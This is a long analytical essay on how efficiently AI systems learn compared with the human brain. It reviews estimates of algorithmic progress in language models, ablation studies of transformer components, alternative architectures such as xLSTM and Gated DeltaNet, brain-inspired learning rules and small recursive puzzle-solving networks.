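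A few well-chosen settings could still greatly reduce the data a system needs. Early game-playing programs failed badly at Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must explore for a long time before scoring a point. Agent57, a later DeepMind program, beat the human benchmark on this game and 56 others, partly because its developers rewarded it for reaching unfamiliar situations. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, has suggested that innate rewards may explain much of how people learn from so little data, while Byrnes emphasizes the learning algorithm more.

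Finding even a short piece of information can take a lot of computation. A modern encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, but no computer could find it by trying every possibility. Similarly, the genome is small enough that evolution's contribution would be easy to store, but researchers might still need a lot of computation to find it.

An experiment published in 2026 tried to imitate this division of labour between evolution and learning. Each network inherited its starting weights from a parent, with small random changes, and then learned a task by gradient descent. The networks that did best after learning became the next parents, but they passed on their starting weights, not their learned ones, much as people pass on their genes but not their education.

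One task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, newborn networks kept it up for about 5 steps, no better than random networks. Their choices of direction did, however, resemble those of trained networks somewhat more than chance would predict. The other task was to learn facts about a small set of plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. A network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 passes over the facts on average, compared with 148 for a network after 4,000 generations of evolution.

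This is good evidence that evolution can speed up learning about tenfold without supplying the finished skill. However, with 100 networks in each generation and 100 passes for each network, evolution used about 40 million passes to save 1,449 per trained network. It would reduce the total number of passes only if the developers then trained more than 27,000 networks. The networks also evolved on the same small task that they later had to learn, and they inherited every weight, which the human genome is too small to allow. We therefore can't infer from this how much evolution helps people learn things their ancestors never did.

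A developer who copied the brain's learning algorithm could train a model using only the compute a brain uses in a lifetime, plus whatever it takes to supply any innate settings they couldn't copy. Evolution's past computation is relevant to how hard the algorithm is to find.

### Learning to drive

People often give driving as an example of human efficiency. A teenager learns to drive in perhaps 30 hours of practice, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised system. Critics answer that the teenager has already spent about 17 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, so the 30 hours are more like fine-tuning than training from scratch.

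Prior knowledge makes a large difference. Rachit Dubey and colleagues asked people to play a simple platform game, then disguised its objects so that ladders, keys and monsters were no longer recognizable. Players finished the original game in under 2 minutes but took over 20 on the disguised version, because they couldn't use most of what they already knew about the world.

Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours with billions of miles is unfair, but he concludes that no general learning algorithm as good as the brain's is available. Anyone who had one could let it spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. That would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

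One critic replied that the car's computer may be the problem. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, while a brain has at least 3,000 times as many synapses. The critic estimated a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, with modest additions, could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person.

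The size of the car's computer doesn't fully answer Byrnes, because a company could first show in a data centre that the method worked. Compute in a data centre doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. At the brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, 18 years of learning would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's total. If that estimate is roughly right, companies have had enough compute for years and probably lack a method. But if the true figure is a thousand times higher, the experiment would be among the most expensive ever run, and we could conclude much less from the fact that no company has done it.

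### Energy

Yudkowsky and Cannell also disagree about how close the brain is to the physical limits of computing. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. At this minimum, a 20-watt brain at body temperature could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Yudkowsky thinks the brain is far from the limit. Cannell answers that reliable operations need much more than the minimum, and that most of the energy in any conventional computer, including the brain, goes into moving signals along wires. Critics have suggested colder chips and optical or superconducting connections, but Cannell doubts that these could bring gains of many orders of magnitude soon.

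Even if Cannell is right, the brain could be running a poor algorithm on excellent hardware. Sorting a million names takes about 5 × 10^11 comparisons with a crude method that repeatedly swaps neighbours, but about 2 × 10^7 with a good one. More efficient hardware can reduce the energy used per comparison, but not the number of comparisons. Cannell argues that evolution probably made the brain's software efficient too, since it had as much time to improve the software as the hardware, but he admits that this part of his case is softer and less quantitative.

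People often take the brain's low energy use as a sign of a better algorithm. A 20-watt brain uses about 2 × 10^10 joules in 30 years. Training GPT-6 Astra on H100 chips, which draw up to 700 watts each, would use about 33,000 times as much energy if the chips ran at their peak rate. The table splits that ratio into the number of operations and the energy used per operation.

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Operations, model ÷ brain | Energy per operation, chip ÷ brain |
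|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 94,000 | 0.35 |
| 10^15 | 940 | 35 |
| 10^17 | 9.4 | 3,500 |

The factors in each row multiply to about 33,000. The same difference in energy could therefore come almost entirely from the brain's hardware, or entirely from the brain needing fewer operations, depending on how much computation we think a spike performs.

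## What past efficiency gains consisted of

The best-known estimate is that developers needed about 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2014 to train a language model of the same quality. If that gain came from a steady supply of new algorithms, another thousandfold gain would take a little over six years at the same rate. If most of it came from one or two changes, the next thousandfold gain may depend on finding another one that large.

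The estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using a scaling law like Chinchilla's in which every parameter and every training token counts for more the later a model appeared. A model with N parameters published in year Y counts as having

N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

parameters, where Y₀ is a reference year and g is the yearly rate of improvement. Training data has its own rate. The rates that best fit the published results imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7.5 months. Over the nine years from 2014, this multiplies to about 22,000.

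The halving time could be anywhere from about 2 to 22 months, and at 22 months the total gain would be only about 30-fold. Ho and colleagues described the 22,000-fold gain as a naive extrapolation, and found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Their formula also gives an improvement the same value at every scale of compute. They tried versions in which the slopes changed over time, and these fitted almost as well, so the data couldn't show whether the gains depended on scale.

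### Removing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain, in a study first released in November 2025 and later revised. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | What it does | Gain in compute |
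|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each step, not after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Adapts the size of each parameter's adjustments | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the network where each token stands | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | Replaces an older nonlinear function | 1.17 |
| Simpler normalisation formula | Leaves out one step of the rescaling | 1.09 |
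| Newer learning-rate schedule | Changes how fast the adjustments shrink during training | under 1.05 |

Even these modest gains overstate the total when multiplied together. With the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer included, the product implies that a modern transformer should need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM at this scale, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four changes made since 2017, the product is 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33.

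Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing a network to a car. A Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. In the same way, swapping old components into a modern network one at a time makes each modern component look more valuable than it is. The exact numbers depend on the method. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted lines gives 2.7 for the changes since 2017 and 5.9 for the whole move from the LSTM.

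Some improvements are hard to test in a network this small, so the estimates for them come from other papers. A mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its parts for each token, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 2. Better ways of splitting text into tokens might cut it by a factor of 1.6, and better data by a factor of 3. Multiplied together with the measured 7.9, these give about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 to explain.

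### An advantage that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both architectures at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They fitted a line to the best results of each, using the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9:

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

C is training compute in FLOP. Ten times the compute shrinks the gap between loss and the floor by 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The transformer's earlier-described gains of 7.9 and 29 times were at losses of 5.3 and 4.4. On the fitted lines, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. An early transformer without the later improvements had almost the same slope as a modern one, so those improvements seem to give about the same efficiency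 gain at different scales.

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided their compute between network size and data. Under the Kaplan scaling law, which OpenAI published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would train a network 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times the data. DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed in 2022 that the two should grow about equally. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this correction multiplies efficiency by only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and by about 130 at 10^26. These figures assume that developers would otherwise have followed the Kaplan law, and it is unclear how many did.

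Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives this reconstruction:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla balance | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from the measured 1.33 and the factor of 2 assumed for mixture-of-experts networks. The reconstruction falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. The real gap may be larger, because the 22,000 covers nine years, while the reconstruction starts from methods available in 2012.

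By contrast, Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only a 9.6-fold gain. A formula that ties improvement to the date can count the transformer's growing advantage as new progress every year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagines that nobody improved the algorithm between 2018 and 2025, but developers kept training larger transformers. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold with scale over those seven years, it would look like progress of about 39% a year. A commenter replied that the data include models of different sizes from the same year, which should help separate the effect of size from that of date. But size and date are strongly correlated in the data, so the two effects are likely to be poorly separated.

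### How far to trust the extrapolation

The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. An LSTM would need about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match the 2023 transformer, and nobody is known to have trained one with that much compute. Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 estimate, described this step as "heroically extrapolating" in his 2026 review for Epoch AI, though he thinks the results are quite a bit of evidence that much of the measured progress depended on scale.

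Small errors in the slopes change the total a lot over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a total of 6,930 from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, twice the current figure.

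The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. With better settings, the LSTM might fall less far behind. Experiments in speech recognition also found that transformers have a steeper scaling slope, but other researchers have reported that changing the architecture or optimiser hardly affects the slope. The share of the gain from the two large changes is more certain than the total, because they supplied most of the gain in every version of the calculation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

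### Core algorithms, hardware and data since 2018

Byrnes used these results to estimate how much the core learning algorithm has improved since the transformer. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts networks, 1.5 for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for newer changes they didn't test. Multiplied together, these give about 9, which he rounds to "maybe 10×", or roughly 30% a year.

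Byrnes leaves out some important work because it is hard to express as a gain in efficiency. Several inventions let transformers handle much longer texts without running out of memory. Reasoning training gave models abilities they had barely had before. Epoch AI has estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the training compute, though they also used more compute per answer. Byrnes also counts the work of adapting software to new chips separately. This work can save a lot of money, but the savings are limited because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.

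He checked his estimate against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but cost only $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold fall in cost might divide up:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
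| Optimisation for particular chips and set-ups | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

Only better algorithms and better data reduce the number of operations needed. On these figures, they cut training compute about 40-fold, with a factor of 5 coming from the algorithm. This split is a guess that shows Byrnes's view could fit the facts, and he says he has no experience training language models.

Patel and Han have since measured part of it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7, close to Byrnes's 5. Replacing the data improved it by a factor of 12. Making both changes improved it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 57% a year.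 Multiplying the separate gains would give 44, which overstates the combined gain, as it did in the experiments on single components.

The factor of 12 may not apply to the largest models. Carefully chosen text helps a small network because it can't store much, but a large one has room for nearly everything. Patel and Han also think that work on architectures mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible. Training at that scale used to break down because the adjustments grew out of control or the chips ran out of memory. Fixing these problems may make little difference in a small experiment, but without the fixes the extra compute would have been useless.

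Leading companies know more about efficiency gains than they publish. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds improvements that multiply efficiency, often by about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10. He guessed that together they raised efficiency about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects double counting. A company that buys more chips may find that they sit idle more often, and then fix the problem. It may count the chips as more compute and the fix as better software, even though the fix only returned idle time to its earlier level.

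A commenter on Byrnes's essay wrote that the field has produced more than 40 innovations, and listed about 15 that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including an optimiser called Muon that may halve the compute needed by itself. Their study covered progress up to 2023, so many of these innovations came too late to be included. Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), also attributes most of the gains to data, but he saw signs that Muon, new forms of attention and reinforcement learning were starting to make algorithms matter more.

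### Estimates of much faster progress

Other researchers' estimates are far higher. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how quickly the least compute needed to reach a given test score fell among models released between 2023 and 2025. Across about a dozen scores, the median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released 7.5 months apart. The newer one did better with a tenth of the compute.

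The slowest line falls about twofold a year and the fastest about 30,000-fold, and some lines have only two models on them. One critic argued that this spread makes the method unreliable, and that the average was high largely because of models like xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor efficiency. Without Grok 3 and one other large model, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. The critic still thought 16 was too high, because developers increasingly train models to do well on popular tests, but agreed that 3 was too low. Scher's own estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200.

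The difference arises mainly because Scher set out to measure how quickly an ability spreads, so he includes savings from distillation, which still requires a large teacher model. He also leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use on each answer.

Test results from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 show the same contrast between small models and the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that the compute major developers needed to reach a low score fell by a factor of 50. But progress shared by the whole field from early 2023 to late 2024 was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute, and differences in compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The compute used for the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the same period.

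They also found that the same company can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. A difference that large is hard to attribute to core algorithms, which a company's models presumably share. It probably reflects differences in data, distillation and how closely each model's training matches the test.

| Estimate | What improved | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | Published training recipes | 1.24 |
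| Byrnes, since 2018 | Core learning algorithm | about 1.3 |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | Public datasets | 1.51 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Algorithms and data, for a given loss | about 3 |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2023–2024 | Methods shared across the field | 3 to 4 |
| Scher, 2023–2025 | Everything, including distillation | 16 to 60 |

Anson Ho's best guess in 2026 was that the efficiency of training as a whole rose tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, he noted, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier and has a quite similar design. He called that "crazy" and suggested that data and scale explain most of it. Researchers find slower progress when they define an algorithm more narrowly. For the core learning procedure, the best evidence so far supports gains of 20% to 30% a year.

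### An exhausted approach or a single precedent

These slow rates suggest little is left to find in the present approach. Thousands of researchers have worked on transformers since 2017, with strong financial reasons to make them cheaper, and have improved the core algorithm about tenfold. At 30% a year, a thousandfold gain would take 26 years, or longer if the easiest improvements are already gone.

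Byrnes draws this conclusion too, but only within a single approach. He thinks people quickly get close to the limit of their current method, and then need a new method to make further progress. He cites Christiano's 2018 claim that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software tools and data of 2017, could plausibly have come close to the state of the art in three years. So the slow progress of transformers doesn't make Byrnes doubt that a different kind of learner could do much better. He admits that the history of language models is only weak evidence about a different kind of AI.

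The transformer is a precedent for a large gain from one change. It improved efficiency by a factor of several hundred at the scale of 2023, if the extrapolation is right. Another new architecture could do the same, but the transformer is only one case, and far fewer people had tried to improve the network it replaced than have since tried to improve the transformer. It is also still trained by gradient descent, so it is little evidence of how much compute a new way of learning could save.

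Gundlach and colleagues warn that small experiments might not reveal the next such change, which would lower search coverage. The Chinchilla correction, for example, gave almost no benefit at the scales where Kaplan's team had worked. The transformer is a poor example, because on the fitted lines it catches up with the LSTM at about 10^13 FLOP, which a leading chip from 2022 can perform in a hundredth of a second. Anyone who tried a transformer on a reasonable amount of text would have seen that it was better than the LSTM.

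The same arithmetic limits how large an advantage a new architecture could have without showing it in small tests. Suppose its line is about 1.4 times as steep as the transformer's, which is the transformer's own ratio to the LSTM. To match a 10^26 FLOP transformer with a thousandth of the compute, it would have to overtake the transformer at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. By 10^20 FLOP, which one gaming card can still handle, it would already be about 20 times as efficient, and anyone who tested it would probably notice. Its line would have to be twice as steep as the transformer's for it to stay behind until 10^20 FLOP and still need only a thousandth of the compute at 10^26. That is possible, but the transformer's gain over the LSTM is not a precedent for it. A thousandfold improvement is therefore more likely to come from an idea that nobody has tried properly than from one that researchers tested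 and wrongly rejected.

### What scale-dependence does to forecasts

Past efficiency gains may have depended on growing compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as developers scaled up, but would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Those figures come from the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, who later revised the gains downwards. Even at the slower rate, most of the gain came from the transformer.

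People with small budgets gained much less than the headline figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the decade's algorithmic progress at 10^16 FLOP was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from better hardware under Moore's law. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* bases one of its estimates of progress on only the part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale, which is 2.6-fold over 11 years, or about 9% a year.

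Yearly rates also depend on what researchers use as the starting point. Take a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all built in the same way. Compared with LSTMs, they appear to become 63% more efficient every year. Compared with ordinary transformers, they have a constant advantage of 2, so they don't improve at all. A forecaster who extends the first trend could predict enormous gains that no developer of transformers would ever see. (The constant 2 is itself doubtful. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts networks also grew with scale, reaching 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20 times at 10^20 in the other.)

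Forethought argues that algorithms could improve either slowly or quickly if compute stops growing. It compares undiscovered algorithms to a series of pools, each of which opens once training runs are large enough for the algorithms in it to make a difference. Researchers have already explored the pools that opened at small scales. Those that open at 10^27 FLOP or more could hold far more or far less, and past progress is a poor guide to which. Larger runs would also make good ideas easier to recognise. For example, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale.

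A limit on the size of training runs could therefore remain effective for longer than governments expected, because fewer of the new algorithms would help developers who stay below it. A policy of letting compute grow while restricting algorithms would be harder to maintain.

Researchers may also have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies were paying for large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if compute stopped growing, or if an AI had to improve itself with a fixed amount, research might shift toward algorithms that make better use of small runs, which academic laboratories already work on to some extent. Progress at small scales would then have been slow partly because little effort went into it.

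## Attempts to find a better learner

Researchers have tested many alternatives to the transformer and to backpropagation. By late 2026, the best-documented new architecture needed between half and two-thirds as much training compute as a comparable transformer. The learning rules modelled on the brain needed more compute than backpropagation. AI systems have also begun to search for better learning algorithms, though most of their discoveries improve methods people already use.

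### Rival architectures

A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM instead keep a memory of fixed size, as the LSTM did, but in a form that lets chips process a whole text in parallel during training. In the simplest designs of this kind, the memory is a grid of numbers S, and each token changes it by the rule

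new S = γ × old S + v kᵀ

The list of numbers k is a label, v is the content to store under it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older content fade. Multiplying S by another list of numbers retrieves what the network stored under labels similar to that list. Gated DeltaNet, a more recent design, also erases some of the old content under a label before storing new content there.

xLSTM has beaten the transformer in a large test. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs with up to 7 billion parameters and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. For any given amount of compute, xLSTM had the lower loss. But among the best models for each budget, an xLSTM and a transformer of the same size performed almost equally well. xLSTM probably won because its cheaper memory left more compute for a larger network. Several of the researchers work at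 NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, and their transformers used full attention in every layer, which many recent models avoid.

The most informative comparison uses a model that mixes the two designs. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of its layers and attention in the rest, on up to 6 trillion tokens. They compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size with nearly the same training recipe. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. Those are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2.

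A twofold gain would matter much more if it grew with scale. To test this, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models under matched conditions and fitted a scaling law to each architecture. They couldn't distinguish the slopes. The clearest difference was in the data term's coefficient, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. With their shared exponent of 0.22, the transformer needs (94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times, as much data as the hybrid to make that term equally small. They project savings of 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times at 70 billion, so this design seems unable to deliver a thousandfold gain at any realistic size.

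Other comparisons found even smaller differences. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, compared a transformer with six hybrids, including one built with Mamba-2, and found that the loss curves closely overlapped. Their models were much smaller than Olmo Hybrid, and their version of Gated DeltaNet lacked a change that lets the memory swap two stored items. The recurrent designs also differ little from each other. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) reports an average perplexity of 13.66 for its own design and 14.27 for RWKV-7, after training both with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices for the next token, so lower is better.

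### Two explanations for parity

Such different designs may end up so close together because the data limits them all. Any good learner picks up the common patterns in text early, but the rarer a pattern is, the more text it takes to learn. If the rarity of the remaining patterns determines how fast the loss falls, all sufficiently flexible networks will follow nearly the same line, and a new learning rule wouldn't help much.

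The limit may instead come from how people train these networks. They all learn by gradient descent to predict the next token, usually with optimisers and settings that developers refined on transformers. If so, a system that learned in another way might follow a much better scaling line on the same text.

The old LSTM does not fit simple versions of either explanation. It learned from the same text by the same method as the transformer, yet Gundlach and colleagues found that its loss fell more slowly as compute grew. Architecture can therefore be a bottleneck too. The newer designs may have removed the LSTM's bottleneck and now be limited by either the data or the training method.

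The data explanation also has to account for methods that learn more from the same text. The ensembles of Kim and colleagues and the *q0* recipe did this with ordinary networks, so standard training clearly leaves a lot in the text unlearned. But both methods used extra compute, so they don't show that a better line exists when compute is the constraint.

Selective publication may also explain some of the parity. Researchers rarely publish an architecture that does much worse than the transformer, and a company that found a much better one might not publish it. To tell the two main explanations apart, someone would have to train similar networks on the same text with a different learning rule that works at least as well as backpropagation, and nobody has yet published such a rule.

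### Learning rules modelled on the brain

Most of the alternatives try to avoid backpropagation's backward pass, which neuroscientists doubt the brain can carry out. The backward pass also delays updates to a network's early layers until its computations for the later layers are done.

Predictive coding is the closest to backpropagation. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, used a version that works like this:

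1. The network processes an image in the ordinary way, so each layer's activity matches the prediction from the layer before.
2. The program nudges the output slightly towards the correct answer, which creates a mismatch in the last layer.
3. Each layer repeatedly adjusts its activity to reduce the mismatches with its neighbours, until the network settles.
4. Each connection then changes to reduce the mismatch that remains in its own layer.

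A 10-layer network trained this way on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, left the right category out of its top five guesses for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained with backpropagation. This was the first success with predictive coding on full-size ImageNet. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley had trained networks of up to 128 layers in *μPC* (2025), but only on simple classification tasks.

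The settling step takes a lot of compute. Kerjan and colleagues found that it works best with about as many rounds as the network has layers, and their most accurate version settles twice, with the output nudged once towards the answer and once away from it. If a round takes about as much arithmetic as one step of backpropagation, a 10-layer network needs roughly 20 times the compute for each update, and a deeper one needs more. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* points to a possible solution, chips that settle physically instead of simulating the process.

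 On ordinary chips, as the same 2026 paper notes, the settling only adds work.

A more basic reason not to expect this version to save compute is that, as the nudge gets weaker, the changes it makes to the connections become identical to those of backpropagation. At best, it learns as much from each image while using more compute. Predictive coding could beat backpropagation only if the brain's form of it does something other than approximate the same calculation.

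Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm (2022) departs further from backpropagation. Each layer learns separately to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false examples, and no error signal passes between layers. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) used the algorithm to train small transformers on web text. They also tried a method closer to backpropagation, in which each layer learns separately to predict the next token. The table gives the perplexities for three of the five model sizes they tested.

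| Parameters | Training tokens | Backpropagation | Each layer predicts separately | Forward-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 0.14 billion | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 30 million | 0.60 billion | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 124 million | 2.48 billion | 28 | 42 | 258 |

The largest forward-forward network did much worse than the smallest one trained with backpropagation, despite using about 300 times the compute. The milder method also fell further behind as the networks grew. If both methods do the same amount of arithmetic per token, interpolating between the results suggests that the milder method used about 1.6 times the compute backpropagation would have needed to match it at 16 million parameters, and about 9 times at 124 million.

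Wu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the missing signal between layers. Without it, deeper layers tend to learn nearly the same features as those before them. When the researchers let the signal pass between layers within blocks of a 12-layer image network, accuracy rose steadily with block size, from 53% with one layer per block to 79% with all twelve layers in one block, compared with 86% for backpropagation.

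Results on small images can make forward-forward look more promising than it is. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) reports an improved version that correctly classified 91.8% of the tiny pictures in the CIFAR-10 test. On full-size photographs in 100 categories, the same approach got 49.4% right, while a different and larger network trained with backpropagation had reached 75.6%. Forward-forward was also expected to save memory, but on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes, backpropagation used less memory and ran faster.

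Direct feedback alignment sends the final error straight to every layer through fixed random connections. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced those connections with small networks that learn what feedback to give. Their version reached 81.5% to 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer network, depending on how finely they divided the network, compared with 92.2% for backpropagation. The layers can learn in parallel, which may save time but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

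These experiments are weak evidence against Byrnes, because nobody knows whether the brain uses any of these rules. Most of them also test how well a network classifies images after many passes over a large dataset, whereas people stand out for learning from few examples. They do show that a learning rule can resemble the brain without being efficient.

### Very small recursive networks

In 2025, two very small networks solved puzzles that much larger language models had failed to solve. The puzzles come from ARC, a test that François Chollet designed. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million parameters. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at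 Samsung, has 7 million parameters and scored about 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on the harder second version.

TRM runs the same small network repeatedly. Each time, the network takes in the puzzle, its current answer and a set of working notes, then improves both the notes and the answer. This repetition gives it the depth of a much larger network without the extra parameters.

The scores depend heavily on training for the particular puzzles in the test. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers include the example pairs from the test puzzles in the training data and expand each puzzle into 1,000 variants, for instance by rotating the grids or changing the colours. The network also learns a separate label for each puzzle. At test time, it receives the new grid and the label but not the examples, so any information it has about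 the rule must come from training.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM needed these labels, and that voting over many variants of each puzzle raised its score substantially. Most of its performance came from the first round of recursion. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got a similar result for HRM, which still scored 31%, down from 41%, when trained only on the examples from the test puzzles. Most of HRM's performance therefore came from those examples, and much less came from practice on other puzzles.

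Other small networks can benefit from the same kind of training. In *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge*, Talley, Adekunle and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small transformer during the test, and it scored 21.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. Differences in pre-training make a direct comparison with TRM unfair, but a small network can clearly do well without recursion.

TRM also needs less compute than a language model partly because it learns much less. Training it for ARC takes a few days on four leading chips, or up to about 10^21 FLOP at their peak rate. That is about 1/500,000 of the compute estimated for Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025. But the trained network can't read, write or solve a new puzzle without more training. Jolicoeur-Martineau also applied the method to Sudoku and mazes, training a new network for each. The method therefore works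 for other puzzles with a clear right answer, but a network can't apply what it learned from one kind of puzzle to another, and nobody has shown that the method works for language.

### Learning from scarce data

Developers who expect to run out of good text before they run out of compute want instead to learn as much as possible from a fixed supply, even if that takes more computation. Kim and colleagues found that the best penalty on large weights was about 30 times the usual one. This stronger regularisation let them use larger networks and more passes over the text without overfitting. They could then train one network to imitate an ensemble eight times its size and keep 83% of the ensemble's benefit. The small network takes less computation to run, but the developer still has to train the ensemble first.

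With networks of equal size, a method like this saves training compute only if its gain in data efficiency exceeds the number of passes it makes over the data. The *q0* recipe took 960 passes to achieve a 12.9-fold gain, so it processed about 74 times as many tokens as a network trained for one pass on 12.9 times as much text.

The brain seems to save far more data for the extra compute it uses, needing thousands of times fewer tokens than a leading model and only about four times the compute on each. Olmo Hybrid resembles the brain more than *q0* does, because it needed less data without extra passes, but its gain was no more than about twofold.

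### Companies looking for a new method

Several companies exist because their founders think today's methods are not enough. Chollet co-founded Ndea to combine neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains the data. Flapping Airplanes wants to train models on far less data. Yann LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, is developing systems that learn to predict how the world changes instead of the next word. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that learns from its own experience rather than human text.

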